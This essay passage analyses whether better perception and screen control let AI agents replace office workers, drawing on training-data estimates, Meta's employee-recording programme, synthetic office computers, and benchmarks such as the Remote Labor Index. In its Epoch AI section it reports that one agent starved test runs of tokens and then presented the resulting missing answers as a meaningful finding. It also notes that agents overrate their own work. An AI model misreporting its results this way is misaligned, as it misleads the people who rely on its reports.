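Standard Intelligence says that the largest open collection of recordings of computer use that include the user's actions has less than 20 hours of video at 30 frames a second. The figure may be right for office software, but it can't include games. open-world-agents' *Generalist-IDM-1B* was trained on 267 hours of play on 29 PC games with the players' inputs, and Baker and colleagues released their contractors' recordings, though those run at 20 frames a second.

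Money doesn't fully explain the shortage. According to Song and colleagues, one collection of 22,000 hand-labelled computer tasks took six months and cost a little over $32,000, or about $1.45 per task. At that price a million tasks would cost $1.45 million, which a company that trains leading models could afford far more easily than a university. Standard Intelligence's 40,000 hours amount to about 20 people working full-time for a year. A large developer could buy recorded clicks on this scale, so agents probably lack something else as well.

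Such collections mostly contain made-up tasks. A contractor who fills in an invoice for practice doesn't know the supplier and won't hear from them if the amount is wrong.

Developers have therefore also sought examples of real work. In January 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload files they had produced in past or current jobs, along with the request that led to each one, after removing confidential details. This would give OpenAI the request and the finished file, but mostly not a record of the hours in between, when the person tried things and phoned a colleague.

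### How much video and sound there is

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) estimates that the internet holds about 10 trillion seconds of video, or 2.8 billion hours. The estimate is based on YouTube, which had about 14 billion videos with an average length of ten minutes. To compare this with text, the analysts chose to count each second of video as 22 tokens, the same as a still image, within a range of 2 to 290. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) makes the corresponding estimate for text.

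| Public data | Amount | Roughly equivalent text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Usable text | | 300 trillion (100 trillion to 1,000 trillion) |
| Images and video | 10 trillion images, 10 trillion seconds of video | 400 trillion |
| Sound | 0.5 to 1 trillion seconds | 50 to 100 trillion |

Pictures and video might therefore about double the data that developers can train on, which supports the extension claim less than the 2.8 billion hours suggest. This estimate depends heavily on the figure of 22 tokens per second of video, which may be enough to record that someone is peeling an orange. But a screen with 300 words on it needs about 375 tokens as text, by Villalobos and colleagues' rule of thumb that a token is 0.8 words. The next second usually shows the same words, so an efficient encoder can save many tokens. FDM-1's encoder fits an hour and 40 minutes of screen recording into a million tokens,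 or about 167 tokens a second. At that rate, the company's 11 million hours come to about 6.6 trillion tokens, 2% of the estimate for text.

The subject of the videos matters at least as much. Lu and colleagues searched for software tutorials and collected 55,000 videos, totaling about 10,000 hours. Removing stretches without a moving pointer, such as slides and talking presenters, left 7,377 hours. The average video lasted about 11 minutes, and those they processed yielded 39 actions each, or one every 17 seconds. About 36% of the videos were about the operating system and only 16% about office software. People post videos of short tasks, such as changing a printer setting, but not of work that takes weeks, such as getting a tenant to pay his rent.

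The same is true of sound. Epoch AI counts podcasts and music among the main sources of public audio, which therefore includes plenty of relaxed conversation but very few calls like one from a tenant reporting a burst pipe. Private recordings would help more, and there are probably more of them. Epoch AI's analysts guess that WhatsApp users send one to ten trillion seconds of voice messages in ten years, at least as much as all the public audio they counted.

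Both estimates leave out recordings of what people do on their devices, which would be the most useful data for learning office work. Epoch AI mentions them in a note, as one of several exotic sources that might bring further gains. Villalobos and colleagues excluded private data because it poses legal problems and is scattered among companies with competing interests. An employer has fewer of these problems because it owns the computers its employees use.

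### Meta records its staff

In April 2026 Meta was installing software on its US employees' computers to collect training data, according to the Reuters report in CNA's *Exclusive-Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data*. The software captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and took occasional snapshots of the screen. According to an internal memo, Meta's models still had trouble choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that agents need real examples of how people use computers.

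The programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, seems to have gathered more than menu choices. Jacobs reports in *Meta's AI training effort is capturing employee emails and browsing history* that it covered over 200 apps and websites and captured the contents of emails and messages, including some from colleagues abroad. One employee wrote that data like this could produce "an AI that knows which dropdown to click" and what to do afterwards. Another spokesman called the employees' analysis "fundamentally inaccurate" but didn't respond to its technical points. Whoever was right about the programme, the employee had identified what matters for replacing a worker. A model can learn to operate a dropdown from a few thousand examples, but to choose the right entry it also needs the email the person had just read.

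The privacy problem is hard to avoid because the messages that explain why an employee clicked something are often the ones people least want a company to store. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that employees feared the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared they were training their replacements. Meta at first gave them no way to opt out, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme.

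Meta replied that it would use the data only to train models, never to assess anyone's performance, and that it had safeguards for sensitive content. In June it let employees pause the recording for up to half an hour. Hale (2026) adds in *'We have heard your concerns'* that employees could request a permanent exclusion, though he doubted Meta would grant every request.

Later that month Meta paused the programme, Fadilpašić (2026) reported on 23 June in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*. A Meta engineer had discovered that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations, so the fears about sensitive information were well founded. Meta says that taking part will be voluntary if the programme returns. In mid-September the programme was still suspended, and Meta had not said whether it had trained any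 model on the data, so nobody outside the company knows how useful the recordings were.

Meta has not answered the fear of replacement as directly. iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes* quotes a memo by Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, who envisions a company in which agents "primarily do the work" and people direct and review them. Meta was also planning to lay off 10% of its workforce from 20 May, which gave employees further reason to worry.

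Laws on monitoring workers vary widely by country. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that US federal law sets no limit on it and that state laws at most require employers to tell workers about it. Valerio De Stefano of York University in Toronto thinks the programme would probably violate European data protection law. German courts allow employers to log keystrokes only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspicion of a serious crime. A developer that relies on recorded work may therefore end up with a lot of data about American offices and little about offices elsewhere.

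### Computers that belong to nobody

Another way to avoid privacy problems is to invent the employees. *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (Ge, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers built 1,000 artificial office computers, each with the files of a fictional person.

The process starts with a short description of a person, such as a financial adviser who uses long-term market forecasts. A language model expands this into a full profile. The adviser becomes Margaret Forsythe of Denver, who has a manager, a junior colleague and a habit of keeping too many versions of a spreadsheet. The model then plans her folders and files and works out which files depend on others. Software creates each file after the ones it depends on, so a forecast she downloaded in January 2025 reappears in her spreadsheets and, months later, in a memo.

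Next, one agent sets goals that would take Margaret about a month, and another agent plays Margaret and tries to reach them. It searches her folders, writes reports and exchanges messages with simulated colleagues, who give it feedback. An average run has over 2,000 turns and takes more than eight hours. Since each run represents about a month of office work, a thousand runs represent about 83 years.

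Ge and colleagues report that agents did significantly better after learning from these runs, both on tasks like those in the simulation and on different ones. They argue that artificial training data has to include a task's surroundings as well as the task itself, because otherwise agents practise on toy problems. This is a good answer to the weakness of made-up invoices, because an agent that has to find the right one of four spreadsheet versions is practising something office workers do.

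But language models wrote the files and play the colleagues, so the simulation can't include facts about offices that these models haven't learned. If they portray compliance officers as replying promptly and explaining every objection, the agent will learn to work with compliance officers like that. Ge and colleagues say the method could produce millions or billions of such computers. A larger number would add more variety in jobs and people, but all of the computers could share the same mistakes.

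### A year at a large employer

A rough calculation shows how much real work a company could record. iTnews reports that Amazon cut 30,000 corporate jobs, nearly 10% of its white-collar staff, which implies a total of a little over 300,000. Amazon serves here only as an example of size. If an employer with 300,000 office workers recorded six hours of computer use per person on 230 days a year, it would have

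$$300{,}000 \times 6 \times 230 = 414{,}000{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

That is nearly 38 times the size of Standard Intelligence's collection and about 15% of Epoch AI's estimate for all the video on the internet. At 167 tokens a second, it would be about 250 trillion tokens, not far below the estimate for all usable public text. The recordings would also include the clicks. A very large employer would therefore have no shortage of data. An agency with five property managers would record 6,900 hours a year, three and a half times what OpenAI's contractors recorded in Minecraft but only a tenth of the video OpenAI's agent learned from.

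Much of the recording would be repetitive, and some important events would hardly appear in it. Events that are rare for one person can be common in a large company. If each of 300,000 office workers meets a serious attempt at fraud once in ten years, the recordings include 30,000 attempts a year. But if only 200 employees do a particular job, their recordings include about 20 a year, and the five property managers together see one every two years. A takeover or a failed product launch happens to the whole company at once, so even 300,000 people may provide only one example or none.

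Many of the reasons for decisions would also be missing, because people don't type them. When the manager chooses a plumber after remembering what happened last winter, the software records only the phone call. Sometimes the reason is in an old email, which a model with a long enough record could find, but often it came up in a conversation away from the computer.

The recordings include delayed results, but these are hard to connect with their causes. Suppose a property manager's harsh letter in March leads a good tenant to move out in November. At one action every 17 seconds, she has performed nearly 200,000 other actions in between. Training a model only to imitate her doesn't link the letter to the tenant's departure, so the model will learn to send harsh letters. The recordings also don't show what the tenant would have done after a friendlier letter.

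### What practice could add

A defender of the extension claim can reply that models can learn by practising, so recordings don't have to supply all of it. The Minecraft agent supports this reply, because practice took it far beyond what it had learned by imitation. It could learn what worked by trial and error, without learning why players do what they do.

Practice can also prepare an agent well for some rare events. Developers can put a forged invoice into every tenth run, so that the agent sees more of them in a day than an accountant does in a career. But the developers have to know what forged invoices look like, and the agent will be less well prepared for tricks they didn't anticipate.

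With software, developers can also see what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Standard Intelligence tests its agents on 80,000 virtual machines, or simulated computers. It can copy these mid-task, so thousands of attempts start from the same moment. The company uses them for evaluation, but the same technique would let an agent make a ledger entry in a thousand different ways and compare the results.

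The difficulty is scoring what the model does. In Minecraft, the software can detect at once whether the player has a pickaxe, and the researchers also rewarded each item on the way there. Epoch AI expects artificial data to work best where checking an answer is easier than producing it, as in mathematics and programming, and thinks this could extend to other fields. Much of an office worker's day is spent on tasks that are easier to check than to do. Software can check whether the ledger balances, a report contains the right total and the form reached the right department.

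A simulation can't check whether a real tenant deserved two more weeks to pay. It can cover months in an afternoon, but whether the simulated tenant pays or disappears depends on the language model that plays him. An AI agent that practises on a million such tenants becomes very good at predicting that model. This may still be better than no practice, because language models were trained on a lot of text about people who owe money. To find out how far to trust the simulation, the agency would have to compare it with what real tenants did, which involves the long wait that the simulation was supposed to avoid.

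Patel's objection that nobody can replay a court case a thousand times therefore applies to the judgements in ordinary office work, though much less to the clerical part. Bosworth's plan at Meta would partly solve this problem. Agents would do the work, and the company would record where employees felt they had to intervene, so that the agents could improve. A manager who stops the harsh letter in March gives feedback that day, eight months before the tenant would have. But the agents would learn her judgement, including her mistakes about tenants, and the agency would have to keep employing her to provide it.

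## How models with sight and computer control do at real screen-based work

Agents that can see a screen and use a mouse have been available for more than a year. The most direct way to test whether these abilities let current models replace workers is to give an agent a project that a client once paid for and judge whether that client would have accepted the result.

### Freelance projects as a test

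The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, built a benchmark from 240 such projects, described in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Most came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, who sold samples of past work for $41 on average. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and many involve video, graphic design, 3D modelling, game development, audio or architecture. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects took over 100 hours.

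The agent gets the client's brief and files. Trained evaluators, normally three per project, then compare its work with what the professional delivered and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Humans score 100% by definition, though a different freelancer given the same brief would surely fail sometimes.

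Under the instructions, the agent may not ask questions. This is partly fair, because the freelancer who did the work also supplied the brief, and reviewers checked that it was complete. But it removes part of the job, since a freelancer who can't tell from the sketch where the bath goes would normally write to the client.

In October 2025 the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, completed six projects, or 2.5% of the set. GPT-5 completed four and Gemini 2.5 Pro two. Gemini came last even though it accepts sound and video as well as text and images, but it had to work from a command line, without screen control. The freelancers had charged $143,991 for the whole set, and the six projects Manus completed made up $1,720 of that, or 1.2%, so Manus succeeded mainly at the cheaper work.

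Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but nearly every project failed, and two people who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would also agree on about 94% of them. The researchers' manual checks are better evidence of accuracy. They re-examined every success and checked 50 random projects for good work that evaluators had wrongly rejected. They found none, but a sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate of up to 5.8%, so the true scores in 2025 could have been a few points higher.

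### From six projects to ninety-nine

Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, after early reports of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the US government restricted access to the model when evaluators had been able to score only 218 of the projects.

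Newer models have done much better. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), a November blog post by an industry analyst, reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Agent or model | Reported | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | by mid-2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | mid-2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mid-2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
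| Claude Fable 5 | mid-2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The November figures are less certain than the others. Hinchcliffe takes them from comparisons that Anthropic published when it released Fable 5.2, and he doesn't say who judged the work. But each figure corresponds to a whole number of projects out of 240, as a score on the full set should.

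Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, gives no margin of error for the automation rate. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95% margin for a score *p* on *n* projects would be roughly

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

That puts Fable 5 between about 11% and 20%, and Fable 5.2 between about 35% and 48%. The rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 is too large to be due to chance, but the one-project difference between Astra and Opus 5.5 could easily be.

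The best score has doubled about every three months, or about four times in 13 months. That pace can't continue, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%. Hinchcliffe warns against extending the trend for this reason, and stresses that 41.3% of these projects is not 41.3% of jobs.

### A ring, a bathroom and a tree company

One client wanted a 3D model of her engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone, which is pointed at both ends, in place of its rectangular one. She also wanted realistic pictures of the ring in two colours of gold. Fable 5 made a far better ring than earlier AI models did, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. A tree-care company wanted a 60-second animated advertisement and supplied only a recorded voice-over. The newer models produced smoother animation that fitted the speech better.

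The Center for AI Safety's third example is an architecture project. The client sent a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and asked for a clean plan, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Normally a designer builds a 3D model and has software produce the picture from it, so that the picture shows the room as it would be built. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, which didn't match its 3D model, a misshapen block without any surface detail. Fable 5 did best on this project too, but none of its three deliverables was good enough for a client to accept.

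Long projects were no harder for these models than short ones. If anything, success rates were slightly higher on projects that had taken the professional longer. Models can finish in minutes some digital art and code that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

Both of those failures fit the extension claim well. Transcribing music depends on hearing, so an agent whose model takes no sound, such as Astra, has to rely on other software to detect the notes. A playtester has to react to a moving picture, but the test's agents take a screenshot, click or type, and then take another. If that takes two seconds, a character can jump and land without the agent seeing it. OpenAI's 2022 Minecraft agent, which saw 20 frames a second, would have been better equipped for this, though it could not have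 written a report on the game's faults.

In 2025, agents matched professionals on several audio projects, including making sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer from the accompaniment and joining a voice-over to its opening and closing music. Ready-made programs can do most of this work, so an agent can probably succeed by running the right one, without hearing the result.

### Work that satisfies another model

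Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an agent that opens the files in real applications and judges whether a client would accept them. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it accepted about as much work from four older agents as human evaluators had. But it then greatly overrated two newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
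| Four older agents, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The Center for AI Safety attributes the inflated scores to the judge's poor computer use. A judge has to open the 3D project and inspect the shapes to notice that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was fake, and an agent that has trouble operating the software will skip that step.

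A second reason may be that the newer models' finished work had already passed one AI reviewer. The models worked with a critic, another agent that reviewed each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back until it approved the work or the money ran out. This improved the results, since agents tend to overrate their own work. But it would also make the work more likely to pass a second AI reviewer that misses the same kinds of errors. If so, an employer can't solve the problem of unreliable agents just by adding more agents to check them.

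### What the projects leave out

The index excludes physical labour, such as local photography; work that requires contact with the client, such as tutoring; and work that takes time to evaluate, such as search-engine optimisation, whose effect on a website's ranking takes weeks to show. It also excludes project management and other work that depends on a team, and anything that involves testing a client's live website.

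Some exclusions make the test harder. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because models could already do many of those projects, so they would have learned little from including it. They also left out most legal work for privacy reasons. A model's automation rate for all freelance work that doesn't involve contact with people could therefore be higher than its score on the index.

However, the index is probably easier than an ordinary job. Hardly any of the property manager's daily work would qualify for the index, because she has to deal with tenants, plumbers and the owner, and she may not find out for months whether she was right to give a tenant more time. Her work also consists of many small tasks that depend on earlier ones, while every project in the index starts fresh from a complete brief. So Fable 5.2's 41.3% would be a poor estimate of how much of her work it could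 do.

The mix of projects also matters for the extension claim, because video, 3D models and floor plans have to be seen, so weak perception hurts performance more here than it would in bookkeeping. A finding that poor perception caused many failures on this index would therefore not apply to an accounts department.

### Epoch AI gives models its staff's work

Epoch AI has tested models on a different kind of work, tasks its own employees do regularly. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho describes giving agents some of his tasks in February 2026. The agents failed all of them, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

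Epoch AI then extended the test to more of its staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports results from October for six models on five categories of tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Unlike the freelance projects, these tasks require the agent to gather some context itself. Evaluators use a list of the requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average.

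Epoch AI would still have rejected every one of these outputs or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The items a model meets may also be the easy ones. For example, models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments.

When Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented those missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. Better vision would not have helped Astra notice the error, because everything it needed was available as text.

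Fable 5.1's failure at design is harder to classify. It received many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a chart with so much information that readers would have missed the point, while a human designer produced a simple one. Fable may not have detected the crowding, or it may have detected it but not treated it as a problem.

Models did succeed at one task, making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable one on the first attempt, so Epoch AI removed the task from the test and now partly automates it. The test's result therefore depends somewhat on how Epoch AI selects tasks. If Epoch AI drops every task that models can do, they will keep failing the rest, even while they take over more of the work.

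*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard for employees at Epoch AI, a research organisation. In the same month, Fable 5.2 reportedly matched professionals on 99 freelance projects. The two results are compatible because a freelancer with a complete brief does very different work from a researcher who has to decide what is worth finding out.

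### Finished tasks and partial credit

A score on a work test can be the share of tasks that an agent finishes, or it can include credit for parts of a task. An agent can meet 65% of the requirements without finishing any task. Failures compound across requirements as they do over the steps of a long task, so an agent that meets each of ten requirements 65% of the time would meet all ten only about 1.3% of the time.

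This distinction matters for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Its predecessor, which Tianbao Xie and colleagues published in 2024, gives an agent 369 tasks on a computer with ordinary programs, and a script checks the state of the computer afterwards. People completed about 72% of those tasks and the best model of the time about 12%. On version 2.0, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 75 minutes. Astra's score is close to the human score on the older test only by coincidence, because the tasks are different. If the new figures include credit for partly finished tasks, Astra finished fewer than 72.6% of the tasks, possibly far fewer.

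Even an agent that finished most tasks might be too slow for some jobs. Forty minutes is a long time to fill in a form, but an agent can work through the night and an employer can run fifty copies at once. Slowness would rule out only jobs where somebody is waiting, such as helping a caller whose ceiling is leaking.

GDPval, which OpenAI published in autumn 2025, tests models on work from 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with one by a professional, without knowing which is which. They rated the best model's work at least as good in just under half of cases. That same autumn, the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of work, because GDPval concentrates on activities common to many professions, such as writing, web research and administration, while their projects are longer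 and involve many more types of file. A model that does well on GDPval can help a professional a great deal without being able to deliver a whole project.

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes another test, of office work that agents can do without looking at a screen. It has over 600 tasks in small simulated companies that use 47 applications between them. An agent gets a request like one an operations employee would get and acts through about 500 API endpoints, addresses at which a program accepts commands from other software. It is scored only on the data left in the company's systems, so it gets no credit for saying the work is done. On the human resources tasks, the leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 43%.

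Zapier sells software for connecting applications and designed the benchmark, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution. But an agent that changes a personnel record through an API can't misread a button or click in the wrong place, so most of its failures must come from something else, such as overlooking a company rule or changing the wrong record. This is clearer evidence against the strong version of the extension claim than the freelance projects are, because those projects require perception along with other skills.

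### Why the work fell short

Mazeika and colleagues grouped the reasons that evaluators gave in about 400 evaluations. Of the deliverables, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% had missing parts, 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files and 14.8% had inconsistencies between files. A deliverable could have more than one of these problems.

These categories describe flaws in the work, but the extension claim is about what caused them. An agent can fail because it misperceives something, can't operate the software, can't tell good work from bad, or loses track of what the task requires. The table groups the reported failures by the most likely of these causes and lists another plausible cause for each. The causes are inferences from short descriptions of the results, so they are only a rough guide.

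| Failure | Most likely cause | Other plausible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt or empty files | operating software | not opening the file to check it |
| Video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes | losing track of the task | limits of the video generator |
| House that changes from one view to the next | losing track of the task | an image generator that draws each view from scratch |
| Floor plan that doesn't match the sketch | perceiving | drawing inaccurately after reading the sketch correctly |
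| Childlike drawings, crude prongs on a ring | judging quality | poor skill at drawing or modelling |
| Bathroom picture from an image generator | operating software | judging that the picture would do |
| Failed runs presented as a finding | judging quality | losing track of how the experiment was set up |
| Overcrowded chart | judging quality | perceiving |
| Music transcription | perceiving | lack of suitable software |
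| Playtesting a real-time game | perceiving | controls that are too slow |

The short video shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a failure. Some agents had access to Veo 3, a Google video generator that made clips of about eight seconds, so an eight-minute video would take about 60 clips. An agent that submitted a single clip may have forgotten the length in the brief, or it may have been unable to join 60 clips into a film with the same characters throughout. Better senses would have helped little with the first problem and only somewhat with the second.

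Mazeika and colleagues think that many failures happened because agents couldn't check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at something from several sides or trying it out. Checking of this kind takes both perception and judgement. To notice that a ring looks cheap, for example, an agent has to see the shape of the prongs and know how a jeweller would have made them.

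A client could separate these causes by telling the agent in words what was wrong with the ring. If the agent then made good prongs, it had the skill to make them but had failed to see or judge the fault. If it didn't, the problem was probably in operating the 3D software. The critic agent gives this kind of feedback, and it improved results, so at least some failures happened because the agent hadn't noticed faults it could fix. But the critic has the same trouble seeing and judging as the agent it reviews, so these results don't show how much the agent would improve with better feedback.

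### With a screen and without one

The best way to measure what sight adds to an agent is to run the same model with and without it. Xie and colleagues did this for the first version of OSWorld, giving GPT-4o screenshots, the accessibility tree, or both. The accessibility tree is a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen, which screen readers for blind people also use. GPT-4o completed about 5% of the tasks with screenshots alone, about 11% with the text alone, and about 11% with both.

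The picture therefore added nothing once the agent had the same information as text. That was in 2024, and models have since become much better at reading screens. Text descriptions also leave some things out, since the labels in a 3D program can identify the "Save" button but can't describe whether the prongs of a ring look right.

Mazeika and colleagues made a similar comparison with GPT-5. One version worked from a command line, where an agent types instructions and gets text back. The other also had screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The command-line version completed four projects (1.7%) and the version with screen control completed two (0.8%), a difference that could easily be luck.

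The researchers also compared agents' work directly and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, in which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. The odds for a lead of *d* points are

$$10^{\,d/400}$$

The two versions were practically equal. The command-line version scored 436.7 and the other 431.6, which means evaluators would prefer the command-line version's work about 51% of the time.

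The two versions also differed in their other tools. The paper's appendix lists image, speech and video generators for the command-line version but not for the version with screen control. For designing a logo, an image generator could well be more useful to an agent than a mouse. The safest conclusion is that screen control gave GPT-5 no large advantage on these projects. The researchers think this is because the models of 2025 couldn't yet make full use of a screen, and someone who holds the extension claim could accept that explanation.

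### What the higher scores owe to better senses

Nobody has published such a comparison for the newer models on the freelance projects, and their scores can't replace it, because the test conditions changed along with the models.

| | October 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 |
| Agent software | mostly general-purpose agent software | Claude Code or Codex, the developers' own coding agents, with screen control added |
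| Programs | basic tools, and media generators for some agents | over 30 professional applications |
| Time limit | one hour by default for agents with screen control | 24 hours |
| Money per project | at most $30, on average $2.34 | up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Review | little beyond the agent's own checks | separate critic agent |

Any of these changes could have raised the scores. An agent with 24 hours and 3D design software such as Blender can attempt tasks it had no chance of finishing in an hour. OpenAI's own results have the same problem, since it says that Astra finishes web tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol previously did, but it updated the Codex software at the same time, so the speedup reflects both the switch to Astra and the software update.

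The larger budgets also affect what a given success rate is worth. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would cost $150 ÷ 0.158, or about $950, more than the $633 that the average freelancer charged. It won't always have spent that much, so this is an upper limit. But a client would also have to pay someone to find out which results are acceptable. The index's own measure of savings, called autoflation, leaves both of these costs out:

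$$1 - \frac{\sum \min\big(\text{cost}(H),\ \min_j \text{cost}(AI_j)\big)}{\sum \text{cost}(H)}$$

Here cost(*H*) is the freelancer's price for a project and cost(*AI*<sub>*j*</sub>) is the cost of completing it with agent *j*. If an agent fails, its cost counts as infinite, so the client pays the freelancer, and the formula leaves out the money spent on the failed attempt.

The comparison between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 is more informative than the rise since 2025. Both worked in Claude Code with the same applications, screen control, time limit and type of critic. Fable's budget was three times as large, but the Center for AI Safety says this was because its tokens cost more. Fable completed 38 projects and Opus completed 20, so a better model almost doubled the score without any additional sense. Perception may still explain some of the difference, because Fable could be better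 at noticing what is wrong in a screenshot.

General ability doesn't fully explain the scores either. Hinchcliffe puts Fable 5.2 at about 174 and Astra at about 169 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Their margins of error overlap, yet Fable 5.2 reportedly completed twice as many of the freelance projects. Anthropic may have trained it specifically for this kind of work or run it with better tools and a larger budget.

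Someone who holds the moderate version can fairly say that learning to use a screen well is what they meant by adding a sense, and that models are now learning this quickly. The dates are a problem for the strong version, because GPT-5 could already take images, click and type in October 2025, when it completed four projects out of 240. The best score has since risen to 99, but not because models gained sight or a mouse.

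## Whether a model can learn a job, stay on task and be trusted to act

Even if the letting agency's AI agent never misread the ledger or misheard a caller, the agency would still need to know whether the agent would be better at the job in June than in January, whether it could finish a long piece of work without a serious mistake, and whether it should be trusted with the password to the bank account.

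### A working day in tokens

More input can help a model learn about a job. In 2025 an Epoch AI analyst asked why AI had not automated email, even though models write emails well. He went through messages he had received and found that the main obstacle for a model would have been missing information. Answering a message about a job required knowing whether he wanted the job. Following up on a project required knowing what he had said in an earlier conversation, which a model could have learned by listening in.

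But the model has to keep what it hears and sees somewhere, and the simplest place is its context window. For Gemini models, Google counts a second of video with sound as about 100 tokens at the default resolution and about 300 at high resolution. At the higher rate, an eight-hour day takes

$$8 \times 3{,}600 \times 300 = 8{,}640{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

Google recommends the higher resolution for video with dense text, such as recordings of most office screens. Even at that resolution, the model gets only one frame a second by default. The newest Gemini models have a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, according to AI Toolbox, which makes a browser extension for chatbots.

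| Record of an eight-hour day | Tokens per second | Total | Share of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript of nonstop talk at 150 words a minute | about 3 | 90,000 | 9% |
| Sound | 32 | 920,000 | 88% |
| Video with sound, default resolution | about 100 | 2.9 million | 275% |
| Video with sound, high resolution | about 300 | 8.6 million | 824% |

Richer senses make the memory problem larger. A model's context window could hold more than two working weeks of nonstop talk as transcripts, but only about an hour of high-resolution screen video. Patel imagined fitting six months on the job into the window. At 230 working days a year, that much work recorded in high-resolution video would take about a billion tokens, or nearly a thousand windows.

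The screen would not change during much of that video, so an agent can save tokens by taking a screenshot only when it acts. If it acts every 17 seconds, the average in the software tutorials that Lu and colleagues processed, it takes about 1,700 screenshots a day. At the setting Google suggests for computer use, each screenshot uses 2,240 tokens, so the day's total is 3.8 million, still more than three context windows. Some services also limit the number of images. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* gives a maximum of 600 images or PDF pages per request, enough for less than three hours of work at that pace.

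### Longer windows, notes and files

Developers can make the context window longer. Many used to trim their input to save space, but Google Cloud's *Long context* now advises them to start by including everything. But a model doesn't necessarily find what it needs in a long input. In one test, models have to retrieve a particular one of eight similar items hidden in a very long text. On texts of half a million to a million tokens, GPT-5.5 scored 74.0%, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 32.2%, according to a tally by CodingFleet. OpenAI's score doubled between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so recall may not remain the main limit for long.

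Cost is another limit, because an agent processes its context again each time it acts. Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens for Opus 4.6, so a thousand actions with a full million-token window would cost $5,000. Providers charge much less for text they have already processed and stored, but a long memory still costs money. AI Toolbox reports that OpenAI doubles its input price for prompts longer than 272,000 tokens.

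An agent can also write notes, as employees do. Notes take little space, but the agent has to decide what to write down before it knows what will matter. Rewriting the notes can make this worse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory, describes an experiment in which a language model kept condensing its notes. They helped at first, but after enough rounds the agent did worse than it would have without notes. The harm depended on how much the model had written, and no single bad entry caused it. In an office, "Charged double for a call-out on Boxing Day" might become "expensive plumber" and then "avoid this plumber", and the agency would stop calling someone whose ordinary prices are fine.

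The third remedy is to keep every email and recording in files and let the agent search them. Storage is cheap, and the original wording survives. Google's method for viewing only parts of a video works this way. However, PPC Land points out that Google measured the token savings against low-resolution video at one frame a second, so they may not apply to a screen full of small print. Even with the full 88% saving at the default rate, a question about one day's recording would take about 350,000 tokens, a third of the context window.

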